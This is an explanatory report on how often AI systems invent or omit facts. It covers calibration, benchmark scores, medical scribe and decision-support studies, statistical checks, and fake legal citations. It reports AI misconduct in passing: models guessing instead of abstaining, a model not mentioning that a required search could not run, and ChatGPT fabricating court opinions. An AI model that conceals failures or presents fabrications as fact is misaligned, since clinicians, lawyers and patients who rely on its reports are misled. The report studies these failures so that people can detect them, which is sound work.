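Tool A is perfectly calibrated, while tool B is overconfident. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, so both tools withhold the answers in which they are only 60% confident. Tool A gives 175 right answers and 25 wrong ones, for a score of 175 − 75 = 100. Tool B gives 140 right and 60 wrong, for a score of 140 − 180 = −40, which is worse than if it had abstained every time.

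A hospital that had tested tool B could still use it by accepting only the answers marked 95%. It would get 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, for a score of 20. An overconfident tool can be useful if its stated confidence still separates better answers from worse ones and someone has measured how often answers at each level are right.

A well-calibrated tool, however, can be no help in deciding which answers to check. Tool A got 235 of its 300 answers right, so it would still be calibrated if it attached a confidence of 78% to every answer, but those scores would give a doctor no reason to check one answer before another.

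Post-training can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy and that reinforcement learning made the match worse. They suggest a test that doesn't require the model to state percentages. The tester asks the same questions with different penalties for wrong answers and checks whether the model abstains when it should. Good calibration helps only if readers respond sensibly to it, and testing that requires a separate experiment with people.

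### Ways to flag a doubtful answer

A user can look for signs of doubt by asking the same question several times. In semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, a program groups the answers by meaning, so that "1 January" and "New Year's Day" count as the same. It then calculates

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If all the answers agree, *H* is zero. The more they scatter, the higher it gets.

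Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Their paper uses the example for a different purpose, but the method would have flagged these answers, because three different answers give an entropy of about 1.6, the highest possible for three attempts.

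The method would have worked less well on the question of how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". All ten answers were two or three, so the entropy could not exceed 1, and it would have been zero if the model had answered "two" every time. The method detects inconsistency, so it misses errors that a model repeats every time. For example, it would not flag a scribe's error if every draft attributed the husband's transplant to his wife. The method can also flag good answers. If someone asks for one side effect of penicillin, "nausea" and "a rash" are both right but have different meanings. A long note takes more work, because a program has to split it into separate claims before comparing drafts.

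Retrieval deals with missing facts more directly. The system searches a set of documents and passes the relevant extracts to the model, with an instruction to cite them in its answer. Kalai and colleagues mention several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations, but they warn that a model that has learned to guess may still guess when the search finds nothing useful.

The search can also go wrong at the start. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), an AI testing company's announcement of a new benchmark, gives the example of a question about "MCP". This usually stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that does not recognise the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. In other cases, the search tool may be unavailable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests the company ran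 before release, describes giving models a task that required a search they could not run. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

Citations make an answer easier to check but do not guarantee that it is right. The cited page may be wrong, or it may be real but not support the claim, which a reader will discover only by opening it. The model can also misinterpret a correct extract.

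Abstention is the clearest warning for the reader, but a tool could avoid every wrong answer by refusing every question, so testers have to count needless refusals as well as errors. In a clinical note, abstention can also replace a false statement with an omission, as when the scribe is unsure who had a transplant and leaves the transplant out without marking the gap.

### Accuracy and abstention on AA-Omniscience

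The AA-Omniscience benchmark scores an abstention higher than a wrong answer. At its launch in November 2025, it had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields including health and law. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one point, and an abstention scored zero. All but three of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and even the best scored only slightly above zero. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy but came third overall. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, which guessed less, came first.

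Scores have risen a great deal since then, even though the test has become harder. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort gets 79% of the questions right and leads with a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model gets about 12% of the questions wrong. It abstains or gives a partial answer on the other 9%.

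Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Fable 5.2's rate is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has the lowest rate, 4%, so it cannot have answered more than about 4% of all the questions wrongly, a third of Fable's 12%. But it also cannot have got more than about two-thirds of the questions right, because its net score is not in the top three and the third-highest is 64.

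Which kind of model is better depends on the cost of an error. The table compares Fable 5.2 with an imaginary, more cautious model.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 60 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Abstained or partly answered | 9 | 38 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 5% |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 67 | 58 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | 43 | 54 |

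Someone who can easily check the answers would probably prefer Fable, which gives 19 more correct ones. A doctor who has to act immediately might prefer the cautious model, as long as she has another source to consult when it abstains.

Accuracy depends largely on how many facts a model has learned, while the hallucination rate depends on how it responds when it lacks one. A small model can therefore have a low hallucination rate, even though large models have generally learned far more facts. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Developers can also improve both measures at once. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points.

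The hallucination rate can mislead on its own because it ignores the questions a model gets right. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 12 wrongly and abstains on 38, its rate is 12 out of the 50 it did not get right, or 24%. If it then learns the answers to 29 of those 38, its rate rises to 57%, although it still makes 12 errors. A buyer should ask for the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which are enough to calculate the rate and the model's overall accuracy.

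Developers could train their models on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published, but this does not seem to have distorted the scores much. Across 86 models, the average difference between net scores on the public and private questions was 0.2 points. A more important limitation is that the benchmark tests recall of facts, so a model could do very well on it and still summarise a consultation badly.

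### OpenAI's own figures

For GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, OpenAI measured errors in responses to real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The model with the fewest errors, gpt-5-thinking, made an average of 7.2 correct claims per response. If 4.5% of all its claims were wrong, it made roughly one wrong claim every three responses, and most of these were minor. Measuring how often a response contains any error would require a third column.

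OpenAI chose the prompts in its more recent tests because they were hard. Some are conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and others are medical, legal and financial questions. The company warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent ordinary use. The rates therefore cannot be compared with the percentages for GPT-5, and are more useful for comparing models tested on the same prompts.

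In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 in conversations users had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the version updated in August had an error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant, the everyday ChatGPT model it replaced, on all three sets of test prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the high-stakes questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets. The August gains look much larger than July's partly because OpenAI compared the new models with different predecessors. In September, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in flagged conversations, especially when it had little time to reason.

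A 60% reduction could mean a fall from 30% to 12% or from 5% to 2%, and a law firm might accept a tool at 2% but reject it at 12%. A new version also may not improve on the last. Developers who tried GPT-6.2 when it came out in November 2026 complained of more hallucinations, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. Such complaints are a good reason to repeat a test after an update.

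In the August test, another language model with web access graded the claims. This lets OpenAI check far more claims than human experts could, but the grader can make mistakes. It can also check only facts that it can look up, which rules out what a patient said in a consultation.

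## Measuring invented and omitted facts in medical use

The error rate reported for a medical AI tool depends on the task, the unit counted (a claim, a sentence or a whole response), the standard of truth, the severity scale and the reviewers. Different choices can give the same notes a rate below 1% or above 30%. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, which reviews 21 sources, found only five empirical studies or model evaluations among them. The review did not pool the results because the studies differed in their models, settings, outcome measures and definitions of hallucination.

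### One set of notes, several rates

Asgari and colleagues, who worked for a scribe company, describe their methods in unusual detail. They had a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock GP consultations. It wrote 25 notes under each of 18 combinations of prompt and workflow, 450 in all. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician decided when they disagreed.

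The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, or 1.47%. They judged that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, or 3.45%. These percentages have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable, but dividing both totals by the number of notes gives rates that are.

| | Total | Share rated major | Per note | Major, per note |
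|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 44% | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 17% | 3.8 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, meaning serious enough to affect the patient's care. But omissions were so much more common that the average note had over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, which means a doctor who looks only for invented facts will miss most of the major errors.

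Error rates also varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the study's total, even though listing the facts first sounds like a safeguard. The other 17 experiments averaged about one hallucination every three notes. One of the two best prompts led to one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, while the other led to two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

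A hospital buys a scribe with a particular prompt, so the 1.47% average may not describe the one it gets. The best results may not either, because the company tried many prompts on small sets of mock consultations, and the best-scoring prompt probably did well partly by luck.

### The chance of an error in a note

The notes averaged 29 sentences. If every sentence in a 30-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the note is

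1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or 36%. For major hallucinations alone, which affected 0.65% of sentences, the same calculation gives 18%. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would receive three or four drafts a day with a major hallucination to correct.

But errors are probably not independent. A scribe that records a husband's transplant in his wife's note may also list his drugs as hers. At 1.47% per sentence, 30-sentence notes contain an average of 0.44 hallucinations each. If every faulty note had exactly two, 22% of notes would be faulty, compared with 44% if every faulty note had only one. A hospital that wants to know how many notes will need correcting should therefore ask the vendor for the share of notes with at least one major error.

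### Advice to clinicians and patients

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that commented on notes clinicians had already written. Staff at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi could press a button to send a patient's record, without identifying details, to GPT-4o, which returned suggestions on diagnosis, tests and treatment. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians.

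A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 responses from July to September 2024 and found hallucinations, which the study defined as fabricated or clinically inaccurate information, in 50 of them (3.4%). The tool's rate is not directly comparable with the scribe's 1.47%, because it is a share of responses, each several paragraphs long.

Some errors came from local conditions. In 14 responses the model misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. For example, it expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In eight it misinterpreted a measurement. In one case it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres, an error that testing at a sea-level hospital would not have revealed.

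The physicians also judged that 115 responses, or 7.8%, contained a potentially harmful recommendation, and that 37 of these raised major safety concerns. The most common problems were recommending unsuitable drugs and failing to mention an important possible diagnosis. Since only 50 responses contained hallucinations, at least 65 of the 115 contained none. Advice can be dangerous without stating anything false, so a low hallucination rate does not show that a tool is safe. Agweyu and colleagues report that 67 of the potentially harmful recommendations reached the final record at least in part, although follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm.

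*Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* (Qin, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports how four chatbots answered 108 patients' questions about heart failure in August 2025. The researchers checked the answers against US guidelines and other clinical evidence. They counted a response as hallucinated if at least one clinically meaningful statement conflicted with guidelines, lacked evidence, applied a finding too broadly or could mislead patients.

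| Chatbot | Hallucinated responses out of 108 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 | 5.6% |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 7.4% |
| Copilot | 10 | 9.3% |
| Perplexity | 16 | 14.8% |

The reviewers rated none of the 40 hallucinated responses as high severity, a grade reserved for statements that could encourage unsafe action, delay emergency care or contradict core treatment. The ranking of the products is uncertain, because DeepSeek's six errors are compatible with a true rate from 2.6% to 11.6%, and only Perplexity's differences from DeepSeek and ChatGPT were too large to attribute to chance. Only Perplexity and Copilot searched the web. Searching did not guarantee accuracy, but the products differ in too many other ways for the study to show what effect it had.

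Two reviewers with training in cardiovascular surgery classified the responses independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84. Kappa is zero if reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict and one if they always agree. The adjustment for chance matters when errors are rare, because two people who each flagged a random 9% of the responses would agree about 83% of the time. A kappa of 0.84 implies that these reviewers agreed on about 97% of the 432 responses and disagreed on about a dozen, which is a lot compared with the total of 40 hallucinated responses.

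Error rates can be far higher on other tasks. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports that general-purpose chatbots hallucinated in 1,875 of 2,520 assessments of medical images (74%), mostly by describing findings that were not there. When the researchers supplied clinical context, the rate fell from 81% to 67%. These figures do not apply to AI scribes or to classifiers built to read one kind of scan.

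### When users report the errors

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* evaluates an Australian outpatient trial in which 47% of the 43 staff who answered a survey, or about 20 people, reported hallucinations. About four of those 20 said hallucinations were frequent. Staff described notes that listed drugs, allergies, blood pressures or smoking habits that nobody had discussed.

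The 47% is a share of staff, so it could reflect a very low error rate per note. Participants in the trial used the scribe for an average of 75 consultations each. If they noticed a hallucination in 0.85% of notes, the chance that a typical user would see at least one is 1 − 0.9915⁷⁵, or about 47%. The true rate could also be much higher, since staff may have missed errors.

Before the trial began, a senior clinician on the project team compared 18 of the scribe's unedited notes with transcripts and the doctors' own notes. The scribe scored an average of 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination, losing three points in total across the 18 notes. It scored slightly lower than the doctors for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83) and higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). With one rater and so few notes, these scores are only a rough guide.

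### When software finds the errors

Medical Device Network's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a study in which a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one AI summary. Because careful checking is so slow, some researchers use software instead.

Bodanki and colleagues (2026) evaluated a tool that summarises patients' records in Epic, a widely used records system, at seven hospitals. Their program split each summary into small factual claims and checked them for hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims in 671 summaries, or about seven flagged claims per summary, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

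Yesil Science concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight of the facts it presented, but this assumes that every flag was right. The researchers had validated the program on only five summaries, containing 295 claims. It agreed with physicians on 97% of them, which leaves nine disagreements. If the program misses no errors,

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate),

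where the false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that it flags. If all nine disagreements were false alarms, that rate would be about 3% and the true rate of hallucination about 9%. With a false-alarm rate of 8%, the true rate would be only 4%. Five summaries are too few to rule out such a difference in the other 671. Errors that the program missed would push the true rate back up. Medical Device Network reports that another detection program, Hypercube, tended to overestimate the number of hallucinations but also caught some that human experts had missed.

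The flagged share also doesn't count omissions. The Epic tool used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes. Many of the other notes may have been routine, but the summary would miss any important fact that appeared only in them. Length limits can force a tool to leave notes unread. According to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an earlier version at UC San Diego could handle 8,192 tokens (words or fragments of words) of combined input and output. That is roughly 6,000 words, and the notes from a long hospital stay can easily exceed it. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a pilot study of GPT-4o summaries, found errors that needed correcting in 40% of cases and a lack of thoroughness in 45%.

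Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 summaries with second versions generated by the same tool. The two versions had the same meaning in only 38% of the pairs. A doctor who has checked one summary therefore cannot assume that the next version will be equally sound.

### When an inference counts as a hallucination

Doctors' notes usually contain more than what was said aloud, because doctors interpret what they hear. An AI scribe's measured error rate depends heavily on whether it may do the same. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, used a language model to judge notes on 100 consultations. When they told it to flag everything that the transcript did not state explicitly, it classed an average of 35.2% of the notes' content as hallucinated. The rate fell to 9.1% when they told it to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and medically reasonable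 inferences, and gave it reference material to consult. Human annotators found a similar rate of 10.4%.

Some of the first judge's flags were plainly wrong. For example, it rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. A diagnosis is harder to classify. In the paper's example, a man who takes ibuprofen daily describes a burning pain after meals. His doctor orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers but never names a disease, yet the note records "peptic ulcer disease". Vachhani and colleagues consider this sound clinical reasoning, and warn that penalising such inferences will produce models that write incomplete notes.

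The opposing concern is that such content can mislead the next reader. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates. The ulcer diagnosis may well be right, but a colleague who reads it could think the doctor made it. The lenient judge also accepted a plan to consider referring the man to a specialist, because guidelines recommend it. The advice is sensible, but including it in the record misstates what the doctor decided.

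A lenient standard can also let bias through. If the doctor in the invented consultation about chest tightness had not named a diagnosis, a judge might have accepted "due to anxiety" as a reasonable inference about a tired woman caring for her husband.

Even the paper's sample note contains details missing from the printed transcript. It gives the man's age as 54 and his smoking history as "15 pack-years". He said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, so the figure is right only if he averaged about a pack a day. Doctors use pack-years to decide who should have lung cancer screening, so an unsupported figure could affect his care.

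Apart from one worked example, the paper compares only overall rates, so the similar averages of 9.1% and 10.4% do not show that the lenient judge and the human annotators flagged the same claims. Its authors work for Augnito, which sells medical documentation software and has a commercial interest in the lenient standard. But they are right that a strict literal standard counts many harmless rewordings as errors.

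Human raters can also disagree about the label. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 errors in AI summaries of simulated records but called only one a hallucination, so counting only hallucinations would have missed the other ten. In that one case, the summary stated that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was worsening, when the reason in the record was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose.

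Bahamonde (2026) argues in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* that hallucinations blur the distinction between what someone observed, inferred and verified. Assessors could preserve this distinction by reporting inferences separately from unsupported facts. An AI scribe could label each inference as its own suggestion, which the doctor would have to accept before it enters the record.

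### Planted falsehoods

Some researchers avoid disputes over what counts as true by putting a falsehood in the question. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of these, 45 named something that does not exist, so any substantive detail a model added about it was unsupported. They also graded hallucinations by severity, because a clinician who follows an invented protocol may do more harm than one who sees an invented citation.

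In *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar and colleagues used planted falsehoods to test models that support clinical decisions and concluded that the models were highly vulnerable. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues then tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025). According to *New model, old risks*, a summary of that paper by the vendor OwnYourAI, GPT-5 hallucinated in 65% of cases without a safeguard and in 7.67% with one.

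The 65% rate applies to inputs that contain a planted falsehood, so it cannot be the rate in everyday use. Suppose one real request in 200 contains such a false detail. A model that accepts 65% of them would make this error in about 0.33% of all requests, and one that accepts 7.67% would make it in about 0.04%. Both models could also make other errors in any request. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classes the first Omar study as not mimicking real-world use because the misrepresentation was intentional.

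Medical records contain accidental falsehoods. In the Kenyan study, physicians found an incorrect diagnosis in 120 of the 1,469 notes clinicians had written before consulting the AI. Pennic's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) reports that researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, found models susceptible to misinformation in clinical notes. Users can also forget to attach a file. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* reports that models invented a diagnosis 18% of the time when Siddharth Vohra, a student there, asked them to describe a medical image he had deliberately left out.

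These tests work well for comparing safeguards because a tester can give a tool the same falsehoods with and without each one. Predicting how many errors a hospital will see also requires measuring how often its real records contain false or missing information.

### What grading rubrics miss

Companies often test medical models on open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. Another model grades each response using a rubric for that question, which lists what a good answer should include or avoid. In *When Rubrics Fail* (September 2026), Farrow, Li and colleagues tested whether these scores fall when an answer contains a dangerous mistake.

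Researchers took answers that OpenAI's o3 model had written for three medical benchmarks and had another model insert a single error into each, leaving the rest of the text almost unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or false reassurance. Clinical reviewers read a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their judgements they found that the error could change diagnosis or management.

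On all three benchmarks, the most common result was that both versions got the same score. In one example, the rubric did not distinguish a safe dose from one a hundred times larger. Farrow and colleagues score each benchmark by the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties. A rubric that always preferred the original would score 1, and random grading would score 0.5. OpenAI's HealthBench did best, with 0.599. A rubric would score 0.6 if, out of 100 pairs, the original won 35, tied 50 and lost 15.

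A rubric detects an error best when it specifies the fact that the error changes. If a criterion only requires the answer to recommend paracetamol, an answer with a lethal dose can satisfy it. Rubric writers cannot anticipate every wrong number or needless extra diagnosis. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least often, even though clinicians strongly agreed that these errors could affect care.

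Farrow and colleagues also tried a program that splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each. On 380 pairs with tied rubric scores, it flagged the planted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been right. A hospital can take a high rubric score as evidence that a model covers the expected points, but it needs reviewers who read whole answers to find unexpected errors.

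### How many outputs to check

Suppose that a hospital checks 300 outputs and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing 300 correct outputs in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians usually treat any rate that would give at least a 5% chance of the result as still possible. To find the highest such rate, *p*, for *n* outputs, they solve

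(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. It shows how little a short trial can prove. When Asgari and colleagues' prompt produced no major omissions in 25 notes, the true rate could still have been about 12% of notes (11% by the exact formula). To show that errors affect fewer than one output in 1,000, a hospital would need about 3,000 outputs without an error. If it found a single error in 300, the upper limit would rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

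The rule assumes that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the true error rate could be as high as about 2%, even if all 300 outputs appear clean. The sample also has to resemble the tool's ordinary use. If only 30 of the 300 consultations involved an interpreter, the upper limit on the error rate for those visits is about 10%.

Reviewing a sample of 300 summaries at 92 minutes each would take one clinician 460 hours. A hospital could reduce the work by having reviewers look only for major errors, or by using software to flag suspicious claims. If it used software, it would still need people to check a random sample of the claims the software had passed.

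### How far the figures support clinicians' concerns

Good evidence supports clinicians' worry that AI drafts contain invented facts. Even if only 1% or 2% of sentences contain a hallucination, a busy doctor will see hallucinations regularly, and reviewers thought many of them could affect care. The evidence on omissions is at least as worrying, although clinicians complain more often about invented facts.

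The figures give less support to the belief that AI invents more than people do. Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from transcripts, and the clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested AI summaries of 100 hospital admissions for errors in general. Senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts than in physicians' summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Error counts also cannot show whether AI harms patients, since that depends on how many of the errors someone corrects.

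The models in these studies are also old. The scribe study used a 2023 model, the Kenyan clinics used a 2024 model, and the heart-failure study used the chatbots of August 2025. OpenAI has since reported large reductions in factual errors on difficult medical questions. Epocrates reports that a ten-week pilot at Stanford used newer "reasoning" models to draft hospital summaries for 11 doctors. The doctors noticed some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, according to *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* in Healthcare Purchasing News.

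A newer model can also do worse on a particular task. When GPT-5 came out, ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI’s GPT-5 answer health questions?* (2025) reported that hallucinations had fallen by up to a factor of ten. But AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* reported that when researchers gave GPT-5 medical images, it described at least one non-existent finding in 60% of exams, compared with 46.8% for the older GPT-4V. It also omitted more findings (22.2% against 16.2%).

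Hospitals also don't necessarily get the newest model. The UC San Diego tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Studies of old models may therefore still describe some products in use, and good results for the latest model may not apply to the version a hospital has bought. The hospital needs to ask which model the product runs on and test that version on its own records.

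## Checking AI answers in law, news and elections

Readers often miss invented facts in AI answers about law, news and elections, partly because confirming that a source supports a claim takes much longer than confirming that the source exists. These errors should still be easier to catch than those in a clinical note, because court decisions, news articles and election rules are public.

### Mata v. Avianca and later cases

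*Mata v. Avianca* was a passenger's injury claim against an airline, heard in a federal court in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court rulings, records that the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six nonexistent decisions. They had used ChatGPT for research because their subscription to a legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too.

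In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. His *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* accepts that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool, but holds that existing court rules give them a "gatekeeping role" and make them responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He found that they had acted in bad faith, citing especially how they behaved after others had raised the problem.

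Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had found 2,334 legal cases involving hallucinated material by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed his database in October and found 885 US entries involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 12 October.

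In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a lawyer who learns of such an error must immediately tell the court and the other side, and disclose where it came from. It fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, adding that the penalty might have been lighter if they had been candid earlier. Lawyers must also check the output of specialist legal tools. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw, and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal companies, according to Vaquill. In Florida, filings must now include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

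Lawyers can also pick up a false citation without opening a chatbot. A guest post, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), reports that a senior Crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary case to the High Court, and that the *Guardian* understood the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales cases* (2026) reports that journalists who searched published judgments found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

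### Why a case count gives no error rate

The error rate cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers have written with AI. If US lawyers had filed 100,000 such documents in 2026, the 361 cases would amount to about one in 280, or about one in 28,000 if they had filed ten million. The true number of cases is also uncertain, because the database omits false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

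Some entries may not involve AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them but said that she had not used generative AI to write that section. The court did not determine where the cases came from, but it referred her for possible discipline because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. A separate tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed the case as an AI incident, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). Charlotin's database also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and its notes state this.

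Trends are also hard to interpret. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November, when Robert's article appeared. He attributes the decline mainly to better models. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, and some recent decisions have yet to reach him. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, but by the November figures at least 2,217 dated from before October. He must have added at least 33 older cases in those six weeks, so the latest totals will probably rise again.

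The same problem affects comparisons between groups. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Lee provisionally attributes 64% of his 100 UK entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms. He warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. People without lawyers might use AI more often, or they might have nobody to check their drafts. The two men also disagree about how serious the problem is, which neither count can settle. Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered", while Lee had expected better technology to solve the problem by now and still considers it significant.

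Researchers can better estimate the rate of hallucination by checking every document in a collection, including those that nobody has challenged. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations were hallucinated in 2025 alone. That is 0.13% of all the references, but the rate for 2025 must be higher because the papers span several years. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these errors.

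### Four questions to ask about a citation

A reader can check a citation by asking four questions in order:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it say what the answer claims?
3. Does it still hold?
4. Does it apply here?

Asking the questions in this order saves time because a citation that fails an early one needs no further checking. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tools for some of these steps. Anyone can look up a US case on CourtListener, a free website, and developers can use its software to check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million on record. Paid services called citators show whether later courts have overturned a decision. Only a careful reading of the case can establish whether it supports the argument.

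Suppose a lawyer is using an AI tool to help a client who rents a shop. The landlord has kept the deposit, and the tool's answer cites *Harlow v. Dean* for the rule that a landlord who does this without listing any damage must repay double. The case and the times below are invented.

| Question | What the lawyer does | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Looks up the citation | The case is real | 1 |
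| Does it say this? | Reads the 15-page opinion | Yes, but only if the landlord acted in bad faith | 25 |
| Does it still hold? | Checks a citator and the current statute | Yes | 5 |
| Does it apply here? | Compares the facts and the statute with the client's lease | No, the statute covers only homes | 10 |

The citation is real, nearly accurate and still good law, but it's useless to this client. Reading the opinion takes 25 of the 41 minutes. For a brief with 20 citations at the same pace, confirming that the cases exist would take 20 minutes, and reading them would take more than eight hours. The lawyer could save time by reading only the page with the quoted words, but judges often summarise the losing party's argument, and the lawyer might mistake that summary for the court's decision.

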